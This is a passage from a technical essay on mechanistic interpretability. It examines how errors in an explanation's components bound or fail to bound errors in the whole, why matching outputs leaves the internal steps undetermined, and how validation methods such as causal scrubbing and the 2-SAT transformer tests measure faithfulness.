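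Measuring d on intervention data helps here only if the interventions produce states like those the rebuilt components pass on. Swapping in an activation from another prompt may not do so, because the model itself produced that activation. A more direct check is to feed each component and its rebuilt version the outputs of the earlier rebuilt components, and compare the results.

A component that the model uses several times contributes its error at each use, so n in the bound has to count uses rather than components. For example, a network that reads a text one word at a time may apply the same function at every word. If the description of that function is off by 0.01 and L = 1, the error after 100 words can reach 1. The description length that Gauderis and colleagues use counts the function of a repeated component only once, though the wiring still grows with each use. Reuse therefore makes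 an explanation shorter without making it more accurate.

### When each step fails on a few inputs

The recursion concerns the size of errors. A different version applies when an explanation uses symbols, such as "true" and "false", which either match or don't. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses an abstraction map to translate a model's activations into symbols at every step, and distinguishes two tests.

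The component test translates the model's activations just before a step into symbols, applies that step of the explanation, and checks whether the result equals the translation of the activations just after the step. The prefix test makes the same comparison after running the explanation by itself from the original input up to and including that step. Because the component test starts from the model's activations each time, it cannot detect errors carried over from earlier steps.

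Suppose every step fails the component test on at most a share ε of inputs, and let pᵢ be the share on which the explanation, run from the start, is right after step i. It is certain to be right after step i + 1 if it was right after step i and the next step passes its component test. The first condition fails on a share 1 − pᵢ of inputs and the second on at most ε, so

pᵢ₊₁ ≥ 1 − (1 − pᵢ) − ε = pᵢ − ε.

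After i steps, the explanation therefore disagrees with the model on at most a fraction iε of inputs. This bound has no Lipschitz constant. Untested inputs are also no longer a problem, because as long as the symbols have matched so far, the next step receives exactly the symbols on which the researcher tested it.

But the guarantee weakens quickly as steps are added. With 50 steps that each fail on 2 per cent of inputs, the bound allows disagreement on every input. Palumbo and colleagues also give a stronger version, pᵢ ≥ (1 − ε)ⁱ, which assumes that a step's failures are independent of whether the explanation has been right so far. Even with that assumption, 50 such steps guarantee agreement on only about 36 per cent of inputs.

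The true figure depends on how the failures overlap. If each of the 50 steps fails on a different 2 per cent of inputs and no later step repairs the damage, agreement is zero. If they all fail on the same 2 per cent, agreement is at least 98 per cent. We would expect something closer to the second pattern if some inputs are hard to explain, but we can't tell which pattern holds by measuring the steps separately.

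Without any assumption about how the steps' failures overlap, guaranteeing agreement on 95 per cent of inputs after 50 steps requires each step to fail on at most 0.1 per cent. Establishing such a low rate for one step with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 random inputs with no failures, which is practical for a small model. Running the whole explanation on the same inputs would be simpler, which is why Palumbo and colleagues require the prefix test. They point out that a well-known explanation of a network for modular addition (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) came with evidence similar to their component tests, but none that showed how errors build up.

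### Replacing one part at a time

Researchers often test an explanation by putting one rebuilt component into the model, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the final output changes. Even if no single replacement ever changes the output, making all the replacements together might.

Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no answer in three places. Its first two components pass the three copies along, and its third takes a majority vote. The replacement for the first component reverses the first copy, and the replacement for the second component reverses the second. With only one replacement, the two correct copies outvote the wrong one, so the output is always right. With both, two of the three copies are wrong, so the output is wrong on every input.

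For this kind of test, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a bound only under the strong assumptions that no component of the model loses any information and that the map from symbols back to activations exactly reverses the map from activations to symbols. The voting model breaks the first assumption, because a majority vote discards the minority. They describe a similar problem for components that work in parallel, where an intact duplicate can hide a mistake in the component under test. They propose replacing several components at once, but there are too many combinations to try them all, and they do not yet have an efficient version of the test.

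### Bounds for concepts and for chains of explanations

With only one rebuilt part in an otherwise unchanged model, the bound is simpler. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, split a model into a first half, which turns an input into activations, and a second half, g, which turns the activations into an output. An encoder rewrites the activations as concepts, such as "has wheels", and a decoder turns the concepts back into activations. The reconstruction error is the distance between the decoded activations and the original ones. The fidelity error is the resulting change in the model's output. Both are root-mean-square distances over the same distribution of inputs, and if g has Lipschitz constant L, then

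fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

This is one step of the recursion. Because g is the original second half, nobody has to test a rebuilt version of it on unfamiliar activations. Extending the result to a second rebuilt part further along would require one of the two conditions above.

The converse fails, since a decoder can badly distort activations that g ignores without affecting the output. Kůr and colleagues also define a completeness error, the error of the best possible predictor that sees only the concepts. It can't exceed the fidelity error but may be much smaller. If the decoder halves every activation, for example, the fidelity error may be large even though the concepts retain everything needed to predict the output.

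Many concept-based explanations also score each concept's contribution to the output. The scores and a baseline should add up to the model's output. Kůr and colleagues show that the difference between this sum and the model's output is at most the fidelity error plus an additivity error, which measures how far the sum is from the reconstructed model's output. The additivity error is zero for three common scoring rules if the path from concepts to output is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

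A researcher may also simplify a model in stages, first from M to M′ and then from M′ to M″. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) show in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* that even when both simplifications are accurate, whether M″ is a good account of M depends on how one measures the error.

In their example, M is a model of a room with two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, that affect the temperature. M′ leaves out the effect of the second air conditioner, and M″ leaves out both effects. With both set to 100, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.22 between the temperature predictions of M and M′, and 0.39 between those of M′ and M″. These add up to 0.61, but the divergence between M and M″ is 1.52. M gives a 39 per cent chance of a temperature above 1, the lowest value on the scale, and M″ gives a chance of about 1 per cent. (The paper prints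 0.01 per cent, but its own probabilities give 1.2.)

For any small ε and any large K, Rischel and Weichwald construct two simplifications that each have a divergence of at most ε but have a combined divergence above K. This matters for compositional faithfulness because Gauderis and colleagues name Kullback–Leibler divergence as one possible choice of d.

Rischel and Weichwald instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is based on how much a single random draw reveals about which of two distributions it came from. With this distance, the errors in the example are 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, below their sum of 0.42. They prove that the combined error never exceeds the sum. The proof requires that the distance satisfies the triangle inequality and that running two distributions through the same further step cannot increase the distance between them. In the recursion,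 the second requirement means that L is at most 1.

Rischel and Weichwald prove the same kind of bound for components in a chain. If each component turns an input into a probability distribution over finitely many outputs, and each rebuilt version is within ε for every possible input, then n components are within nε, with no separate Lipschitz condition. This is of little use for a deterministic network, because any two different outputs are at the maximum distance of 1, whether they differ by a millionth or a million. Distances that reflect the size of a difference require the Lipschitz condition again. Rischel and Weichwald illustrate this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a step maps two points that are 1 apart to points that are 2 apart, it doubles an error between them.

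In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove an additive bound for errors averaged over interventions. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Because the errors are averaged, the interventions used to test the two stages have to correspond. If someone tests the stage from M to M′ mostly at low temperatures and the stage from M′ to M″ mostly at high ones, the first average has little bearing on the states that matter for the second, and the sum of the two averages may not bound the error from M to M″.

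Méloux and colleagues also give a version for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It requires a limit on the ratio between the probabilities, and it adds a term that grows with the square root of the second stage's error. This term can dominate when errors are small. If the second stage's error is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, a hundred times as large.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, find that their measures of abstraction error obey the triangle inequality for successive abstractions, so the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each stage. They also find that errors do not combine this way when one joins causal effects within a model, either in sequence or side by side, because each effect comes from a different intervention. For example, knowing how smoking affects tar in the lungs and how tar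 affects cancer does not determine how smoking affects cancer, since smoking may also act by another route. One therefore cannot check a large intervention by checking its pieces. A full evaluation considers roughly 2²ᵐ pairs of variable sets for a high-level model with m variables, or about a million pairs when m is 10. Zennaro and colleagues reduce the number by checking only selected pairs, such as each variable with its direct causes.

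### When the worst case is too pessimistic

All these bounds assume that errors combine in the most damaging way, but often they don't. Suppose each of ten components reverses the sign of its input, and each rebuilt version does the same and then adds 0.01. Since L = 1, the bound is 0.1. But each rebuilt component reverses the sign of the previous error before adding its own, so the error alternates between 0.01 and 0 and is zero after ten steps.

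Errors with random signs also partly cancel. If 100 independent errors, each +0.01 or −0.01, are added together, the total can be as large as 1 but is typically about 0.1, because its typical size grows with the square root of the number of errors.

The Lipschitz constant can also mislead, because it measures only how much a component stretches distances in the direction it stretches most. Suppose every component doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, so L = 2. If each rebuilt component is off by 0.01 in the second coordinate only, the error after ten steps is about 0.02, but the bound is still 10.23.

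Later steps may also erase errors. If a language model's top answer leads the next by 3 logits, errors below 1.5 in the individual logits cannot change which answer is on top. Palumbo and colleagues trained a model on the logic problem 2-SAT and proposed an explanation of how it works. The model's last step combines the signals of many neurons, and the model matches the explanation better after that step than before it. They note that a bound calculated from component errors alone would have made their explanation look far less reliable than it was.

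A large bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. Running the assembled explanation on a sample of inputs from a given distribution shows how well it does on that distribution better than any calculation from its parts. But a sample cannot establish what happens on every input, which requires worst-case reasoning.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues tried to turn explanations into guarantees of this kind. They trained small one-layer transformers to return the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its accuracy, but each additional number makes that proof 64 times longer.

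An explanation can reduce the checking required. These models mostly attend to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can use the weights to establish how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one, and how strongly the copying step favours the number it receives. Together, these results cover many inputs, so the model need not be run on each one.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points, with four values of K. They compared the strategies by proof length and guaranteed accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. This suggests a way to grade explanations that doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of test inputs. If an explanation leaves out something important, the proof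 has to allow for it, and the guaranteed accuracy falls.

The main obstacle was the remainder that the explanation did not cover. Suppose we approximate a table of weights by a simple pattern, leaving a small remainder with no visible structure. In practice the entries of the remainder largely cancel, like the random signs above. But a short proof cannot check every entry to confirm this, so it must allow for the worst case, in which all the entries err in the most harmful direction. When the calculation multiplies several such tables together, these worst-case errors compound. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors", and it arises even in a model with a single layer.

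Two later papers extended the method to other small networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, also from 2024, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied transformers that add numbers on a clock face and have MLP layers, which the first models lacked. They found structure in what had looked like a remainder. The MLP's neurons act like the thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve, so textbook limits on the error of such approximations help to give a compact bound on what the whole layer does, without treating each neuron's remainder as a separate worst case.

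In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, from the same year, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross applied compact proofs to networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, and checking the guarantee was three times faster than trying every input. Explanations from earlier work on the same task yielded no useful guarantee. For the other 55 per cent of networks, the new explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but leave a remainder that the proof has to treat too pessimistically.

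## From whole to parts: why matching outputs leaves the components undetermined

Small errors in an explanation's parts limit the error of the whole, though often only loosely. But an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs exactly while its parts are wrong by any amount.

To build such an explanation, take a model that applies f and then g, and choose any invertible function u. The explanation's first step applies f and then u, and its second step undoes u and then applies g. The two insertions cancel:

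g(u⁻¹(u(f(x)))) = g(f(x)) for every input x.

The outputs of the model and the explanation always agree. But the explanation passes u(f(x)) from one step to the next where the model passes f(x), and depending on u, these two values can be arbitrarily far apart.

### Wrong parts that add up to the right whole

Suppose both components of a model return their input unchanged, and a researcher describes the first as adding 100 and the second as subtracting 100. The description has an error of 0 for the whole model but 100 for each component. The 100 could be replaced by any other number, so a bound on the error of the whole implies no bound on the errors of the parts. The description fails the per-component condition at every tolerance below 100, because that condition measures the two errors separately.

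Errors in parallel components can also cancel. Attention heads in a transformer add their results together, so a description that overstates one head's contribution by 5 logits and understates another's by 5 still gets the total right. This can happen when researchers fit all the parts of an explanation jointly to the model's final outputs, because the fit doesn't penalize errors that cancel. They can avoid the problem by fitting each part to the outputs of its own component.

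Rescaling is a milder case. Many networks use units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 makes its output ten times larger, and dividing the weights that lead out of it by 10 restores what the next layer receives. Exchanging two hidden units, along with all their connections, also leaves the network's output unchanged. If the components are single units, the rescaled description fails the per-component condition, since an output of 3 has become 30. But this rejection seems mistaken, because only the scale has changed. If the component is the whole block, including the weights that lead out of it, it computes the same function as before, so the rescaled description meets the condition.

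A later component may also hide an error in the description of an earlier one. Suppose a model's first component computes a score and its second outputs whether that score is above zero. A description in which the first component returns 1 for positive scores and −1 for all others gives the right final output every time. But when the real score is 7, the described value differs by 6, so the description fails the per-component condition at any tolerance below 6, unless d compares only signs.

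Palumbo and colleagues found an example of this in their 2-SAT model, which decides whether some assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies a logical formula. Only 34 of the hidden neurons in its last layer matter, and the final step acts much like a logical OR, giving the answer "satisfiable" if any one of them fires strongly. They described these neurons in two ways. In the simple description, each neuron has a list of assignments and fires when at least one of them satisfies the formula. The more complex description uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to stop a neuron from firing.

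| Description of the neurons | Formulas with the wrong pattern of firing | Formulas with the wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The figures are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence. Anyone who compared only the final answers would have chosen the description that fits the neurons worse.

Redundant components can completely hide a mistake in an explanation. Suppose two components each detect the word "not", and the next step reports a negation if at least one of them fires. An explanation that describes the second detector as never firing still gives the right output for every sentence, because the first detector is enough to trigger the report. The per-component condition catches the error by comparing the second detector with its description, but it applies only to components that the explanation covers. If the researcher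 leaves the second detector out, only a check on completeness would expose the gap.

The per-component condition does not rule out a wrong explanation that agrees with the model only on the inputs tested. Suppose a component returns x and its description is "returns x squared". The two agree on 0 and 1, so a researcher who tests only those values will find a perfect match for the component as well as for the whole. To find the mistake, the researcher has to test the component on other values.

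### True descriptions of a redrawn model

These problems return when researchers redraw a model and then describe the redrawn version. For example, the earlier model that doubles its input and then adds 3 can be redrawn as one that adds 1.5 and then doubles. The redrawn model as a whole matches the original exactly, and "adds 1.5" describes its first part exactly. Both tolerances are zero, but no part of the original model adds 1.5.

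In symbols, the researcher has shown that d(⟦D⟧, ⟦D′⟧) ≤ ε₁ and that d(⟦g⟧, ρ(σ(g))) ≤ ε₂ for every box g of D′. No box f of the original diagram D appears by itself in either condition, so neither limits how far f is from any description. The explanation is therefore compositionally faithful to D′, but not necessarily to D. To apply a claim about g to the original model, the researcher also has to show which component of D corresponds to g and that the two compute nearly the same function.

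*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this failure in a toy model that computes with true and false values. Unlike the features of an ordinary transcoder, each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several later layers. In the toy model, cross-layer transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations and still matched the outputs.

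Suppose layer 1 computes a = "x and y", and layer 2 computes b = "a and z". A redrawn version could have one feature for a and a separate feature that computes "x and y and z" directly from the input and writes the result where b belongs. Both layers then have the right values on all eight possible inputs. But the original computes b from a, and the redrawn version has no connection from a to b. If all three inputs are true and we force a to be false, b becomes false in the original but stays true in the redrawn version. A distance over ordinary inputs does not detect this difference, because in ordinary runs a is never false when x and y are both true.

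An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability research, points out that ordinary transcoders are more constrained, because each one has to predict the model's true activations after a single non-linear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms forced to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Even so, the article finds that transcoders can use a different mechanism from the layer they copy. It constructs an example with a layer that computes absolute values and training data with repeated inputs, whose answers a transcoder could store instead of computing.

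### Swapping activations

Forcing a to be false exposed the error above, so interventions might expose such errors in general. The basic method is activation patching, which ablates a component by replacing its activation with the one from another input. In an example from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), a model should complete "The manager" with "is". If it ranks "are" above "is" after some component receives its activation from "The managers", that component carries information about grammatical number.

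An interchange intervention also makes the corresponding swap in the explanation, and checks whether the model and the explanation then give the same output. The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. This is a stricter test than comparing ordinary outputs. In the example with two detectors, one swap replaces the first detector's activation on a sentence that contains "not" with its activation on a sentence that doesn't. The model's output still indicates a negation because of the second detector, but the explanation's output does not.

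But the test adds nothing to comparing outputs when the researcher swaps everything that passes between two steps. Suppose the original input is 1 and the other input is 5. The model that doubles and then adds 3 has a middle value of 10 on the other input, and inserting it gives 13. The explanation that adds 1.5 and then doubles has a middle value of 6.5, and inserting it also gives 13. The same happens with any pair of inputs, because replacing the entire middle state produces the output for the other input. Any explanation that matches the model's ordinary outputs therefore passes, including the one with the errors of +100 and −100. To learn more, the researcher has to swap part of the state and leave the rest alone.

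Causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022) makes many such partial swaps at once. The researcher states what information each part of the model carries. The algorithm then replaces each activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that should make no difference if the statement is right. For instance, if a part supposedly encodes only whether a number is at least 3, its activation for 5 can be replaced with its activation for 8. Parts that the researcher calls irrelevant can take their value from any input. If the average loss (the measure of the model's errors) stays the same, the explanation passes. The algorithm uses the explanation to choose the swaps, but it never compares the explanation's output with the model's.

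Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried the method on small hand-built programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits from left to right, and they tested all 24 orders of addition as explanations. Swapping the first two digits did not change the loss, since the first partial sum is the same either way. Orders that implied different partial sums scored worse, so the method can detect wrong intermediate steps.

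Their next program took two digits from 1 to 9, computed the reciprocal of each, and reported whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The wrong explanation was that the program checks directly whether x₀ > x₁. These conditions are equivalent for positive numbers. After 10,000 rounds of resampling, the right and wrong explanations both had a loss of 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels. The two conditions can differ when negative numbers are allowed. For −1 and 2, the reciprocal rule gives "true" and the direct comparison gives "false".

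A reader of the study replied that the explanation passed only because it treated the whole program as one block. Splitting an explanation into smaller steps would let causal scrubbing distinguish many programs, such as two sorting algorithms, but it would not help with the reciprocals. Suppose the explanation has a separate step that holds x₀, matched to the part of the program that holds 1/x₀. Two inputs have the same x₀ exactly when they have the same 1/x₀, so the permitted swaps are the same and the explanation passes again. Causal scrubbing can detect which inputs a part treats alike, but not how the part encodes them. The per-component condition can distinguish 5 from 0.2, as long as the reciprocals are separate components and d compares the numbers directly.

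Causal scrubbing can also pass an explanation whose outputs are wrong. Another program by Scheurer and colleagues was meant to add a list of numbers whose last entry was either 1 or −1, but its total was always 2 too high. According to the explanation, the last entry was irrelevant, so the algorithm could resample it at random. This removed the error in a quarter of cases, raised it to 4 in another quarter, and left it at 2 in the rest. The average error was still 2, so the explanation passed. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on each input, which would have revealed the problem. A reader suggested searching for the permitted swap that raises the loss most.

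Palumbo and colleagues object more generally that, in practice, people using either method judge an explanation by the outputs after an intervention and tend not to compare the intermediate states directly.

### When the translation does the work

Comparing intermediate states directly requires a translation between the model's activations and the explanation's terms. If any translation is allowed, the comparison may show nothing.

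Let a model consist of invertible steps f₁ to fₙ, and let an explanation consist of invertible steps h₁ to hₙ that have the same overall function. Start with a translation α₀ that leaves the input as it is, and define the others one after another by

αᵢ = hᵢ ∘ αᵢ₋₁ ∘ fᵢ⁻¹,

where ∘ means applying the function on its right first. By construction, αᵢ(fᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(x)), so after every step the translated activation equals the explanation's value. The final translation αₙ leaves the output as it is, because the two overall functions are the same. For the model that doubles and then adds 3, the middle translation is "halve and add 1.5", which turns 2x into x + 1.5. Under this translation, "add 1.5, then double" fits both components perfectly.

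If the reconstruction map ρ can use a different translation αᵢ at every layer, it can turn the description hᵢ into αᵢ⁻¹ ∘ hᵢ ∘ αᵢ₋₁, which is exactly fᵢ. Every reconstruction error is then zero, and compositional faithfulness adds nothing to behavioural faithfulness.

The trick works only if the steps lose no information, so it cannot turn insertion sort into selection sort. One pass of insertion sort turns both 3 4 2 1 and 4 3 2 1 into 3 4 2 1. One pass of selection sort turns them into 1 4 2 3 and 1 3 2 4 respectively. A translation would have to send the single list 3 4 2 1 to two different lists, so no translation exists.

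Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much stronger result that covers interchange interventions. Their alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which represent each variable in the algorithm. To change a variable, the researcher applies the map, swaps that variable's numbers for those from another input, reverses the map, and runs the rest of the network. The theorem has five assumptions:

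- one can list the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the same task has an alignment map under which the network passes every interchange intervention. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so the map can compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap and return an activation that makes the network output that answer.

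The second assumption rules out a machine that overwrites its memory the way insertion sort does. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it, and they cite evidence that trained networks come close.

They also tried to learn such maps. One task is to decide whether, among four inputs, the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. They compared a small network that solved this task with an algorithm that first computes the two equalities. With linear maps, the match became much worse at the third layer, which would suggest that the equalities are no longer accessible there. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, and accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even when the network had random weights. They did not succeed with an algorithm that stores a copy of the first input, as accuracy stayed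 around 50 per cent. They suspect that the network used as the map was too small.

They then tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, where the model has to name the recipient. Their algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks the right name. With non-linear maps, it perfectly matched untrained models of every size, although these models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but one such map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training.

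These last results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. When the network can't solve it, the map must be supplying the missing computation. These cases are easy to detect because the network gives wrong answers without any intervention. Capable networks are more worrying, because an explanation with the wrong steps can match both their ordinary outputs and their outputs after every swap.

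### Restricting the translation

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's own much more closely. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to think networks store information linearly, but that they can't formally justify this. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. There is also evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which linear maps could miss.

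Another response is to penalise complexity. Specifying a rotation of a list of 16 numbers takes 120 angles, or 960 bits at 8 bits each, while a map that memorises unrelated yes-or-no answers for a million inputs needs about a million bits. These bits would count towards the interpretation cost that Gauderis and colleagues define. But someone still has to decide how many bits a given level of accuracy justifies. Researchers who train small classifiers to read information out of activations faced the same choice, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled it.

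Testing the map on new material is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a different set, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Fixing the map first and then testing it on unfamiliar inputs therefore remains a useful safeguard despite the theorem.

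One could also decide to ignore certain differences. If we ignore only changes of scale, "double, then add 3" and "add 1.5, then double" are still different procedures, because no rescaling turns the intermediate value 2x into x + 1.5. If we also ignore added constants, they are the same. I see no purely mathematical reason to prefer either choice.

Any allowance must be consistent from one component to the next. Suppose two components each double their input, and the explanation's first step multiplies by 20 while its second step doubles. If d ignores scale for each component separately, both descriptions pass, but the explanation's final output is ten times too large. The researcher can avoid this by choosing one scale for each wire and using it for both the component that writes to the wire and the component that reads from it.

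### Close outputs and similar representations

For the last layer of a network, there are theorems on how much the outputs reveal about the inside. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) and each possible answer y into a vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to

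exp(f(x) · g(y)),

so an answer is likely when its vector points in nearly the same direction as the input's. Most classifiers and language models have this form.

Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and the vectors span the whole space, then f(x) = A f′(x) for some fixed invertible matrix A. Equal outputs therefore determine the last layer's representations up to an invertible linear map, which is about the most one could expect.

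This no longer holds when the outputs are only approximately equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0 there are two models whose Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most ε but whose representations are far from linearly related. In the second model, they give the answers different positions and move each input's vector along with its correct answer. They then lengthen the answer vectors, which makes both models almost certain of the correct answer, so their outputs converge while the input vectors stay where they are.

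| Length of answer vectors | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Mean correlation between representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

(A mean correlation of 1 would mean that the representations are linearly related.)

The divergence barely reflects the difference because it gives little weight to unlikely answers. Suppose two models agree on the right answer, but one gives a wrong answer a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion. The divergence is only about 0.00001, although the log-probabilities of that answer differ by almost 14.

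Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement when they trained an image classifier twice. In one model, truck images lay between automobile and ship images, and in the other they lay between automobile and horse images. The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean correlation was only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can differ internally. It is weaker evidence that models with close outputs can do so, because the divergence between these two models' outputs was about 1.1.

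A stricter distance compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely answers count too. If two models are within ε under this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the length of the vectors. Since the dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for vectors of length 2 but 0.0005 for length 1,000. The image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to apply. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other under this distance and had more similar representations.

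These theorems do not cover the earlier layers, which contain most of the components researchers want to explain. They also require two models of the same form, and an explanation written as a short program has no vectors f(x) and g(y) to compare.

### Whether the internal explanation is unique

These results make it hard to accept Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network contains a single correct explanation of its own behaviour. They include uniqueness among the conclusions of their argument from miracles, but give no separate step to support it. One can grant that an account's success would be a miracle if the account were entirely wrong, and still think that several accounts are each partly right.

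The claim is plainly true in one sense, because a given network has exactly one set of activations for each input, and the definition of explanatory faithfulness compares an explanation's values with those activations. But a person cannot follow a list of activations until it is translated into human terms, and how many explanations fit depends on which translations are allowed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi deliberately make no commitment about how networks represent features. If any translation is allowed, every algorithm for the task fits equally well, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

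They also suggest that passing the hypothesis tests of Shi and colleagues is a reason to believe that a circuit matches the network's internal explanation. A test that compares outputs cannot support this, because errors of +100 and −100 cancel, and an explanation with those errors has the same outputs as the model.

A more modest version of their argument still holds. A short explanation that predicted the activations at every layer on new inputs, using a simple translation chosen in advance, would probably have something to do with how the network works. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were neither simple nor chosen in advance, and the one they tested on new names failed. But predicting activations this well would make an explanation credible without making it the only one, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found many rival explanations even in small networks.

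Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that their argument might explain why the representations of different networks tend to become more alike, a trend that fits what Nielsen and colleagues found in wider networks. Even so, this convergence would not single out one explanation, because if two networks had identical activations at every layer, any rival explanation that fitted one would also fit the other.

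## Controlled experiments in small models where every step can be checked

In a small network, researchers can compare an explanation with the model after every step and sometimes list every rival explanation. They can then measure how often an explanation matches the model's outputs but not its internal steps.

### Four tests

Palumbo and colleagues divide a model and its explanation into the same number of steps. Step i of the model produces activations xᵢ, and step i of the explanation, hᵢ, produces symbols such as "on" and "off". An abstraction map αᵢ translates xᵢ into symbols, and a concretisation map γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. For example, αᵢ might turn any activation above 0.5 into "on", and γᵢ might turn "on" into an activation of 2.

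Let sᵢ be the symbols the explanation reaches after i steps when run by itself from the original input. Let M be the whole model and Rᵢ the part of M that remains after step i. The component and prefix tests, which compare symbols, have two counterparts that compare outputs.

| Test | Condition after step i |
|---|---|
| Component test | αᵢ(xᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix test | αᵢ(xᵢ) = sᵢ |
| Component replacement | M(x₀) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)))) |
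| Prefix replacement | M(x₀) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) |

Component replacement puts one step of the explanation into the model, and prefix replacement puts in every step so far. An explanation is ε-accurate only if, at every step, it fails each of the four tests on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Its ε is therefore its highest failure rate across all tests and steps.

Estimating ε only takes a random sample of inputs and a count of the failures. The figures below are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence, so a perfect score on 80,000 inputs appears as 0.004 per cent instead of zero. (Palumbo and colleagues also propose a stricter standard, which they leave for future work. A compiler should be able to turn the explanation back into a network with the model's architecture, or even with its exact weights.)

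### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo and colleagues' main test case is a two-layer transformer trained to classify 2-SAT formulas as satisfiable or not. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₃", and is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables makes every clause true. The training set had 1.2 million random formulas, half of them satisfiable, and the model classified 99.76 per cent of the test formulas correctly.

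According to their explanation, the first layer is a parser that gathers each clause into the position of its second variable. At that position, the attention head attends mainly to the clause's two variables. They showed from the weights alone, without relying on samples, that most of the attention there stays within the clause for every possible formula. The first clause is an exception, but the rest of its attention goes to an opening bracket, which carries no information.

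The second layer then tests assignments by brute force, which is practical because five variables have only 32 possible assignments. Only 34 of the layer's 512 hidden neurons matter, and each responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. The attention heads lower the score for "satisfiable" by up to about 6, and each unit of activation in any of the 34 neurons raises it by at least 2.9. One strongly active neuron is therefore enough to produce the answer "satisfiable", so the last step resembles a logical OR.

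The tests gave the following rates of disagreement. The two descriptions of the neurons are the simple lists and decision trees introduced earlier.

| Step | Component test | Prefix test | Component replacement | Prefix replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.18% | 4.18% |
| Neurons, simple lists | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
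| Final answer, simple lists | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.43% | 0.29% |
| Final answer, decision trees | 0.43% | 1.28% | 0.43% | 1.28% |

The parser's score is perfect only because Palumbo and colleagues count "a or b" and "b or a" as the same clause. If the order must also match, the disagreement is 84.9 per cent. Their choice is reasonable, since order doesn't affect the logic and has little effect on the second layer.

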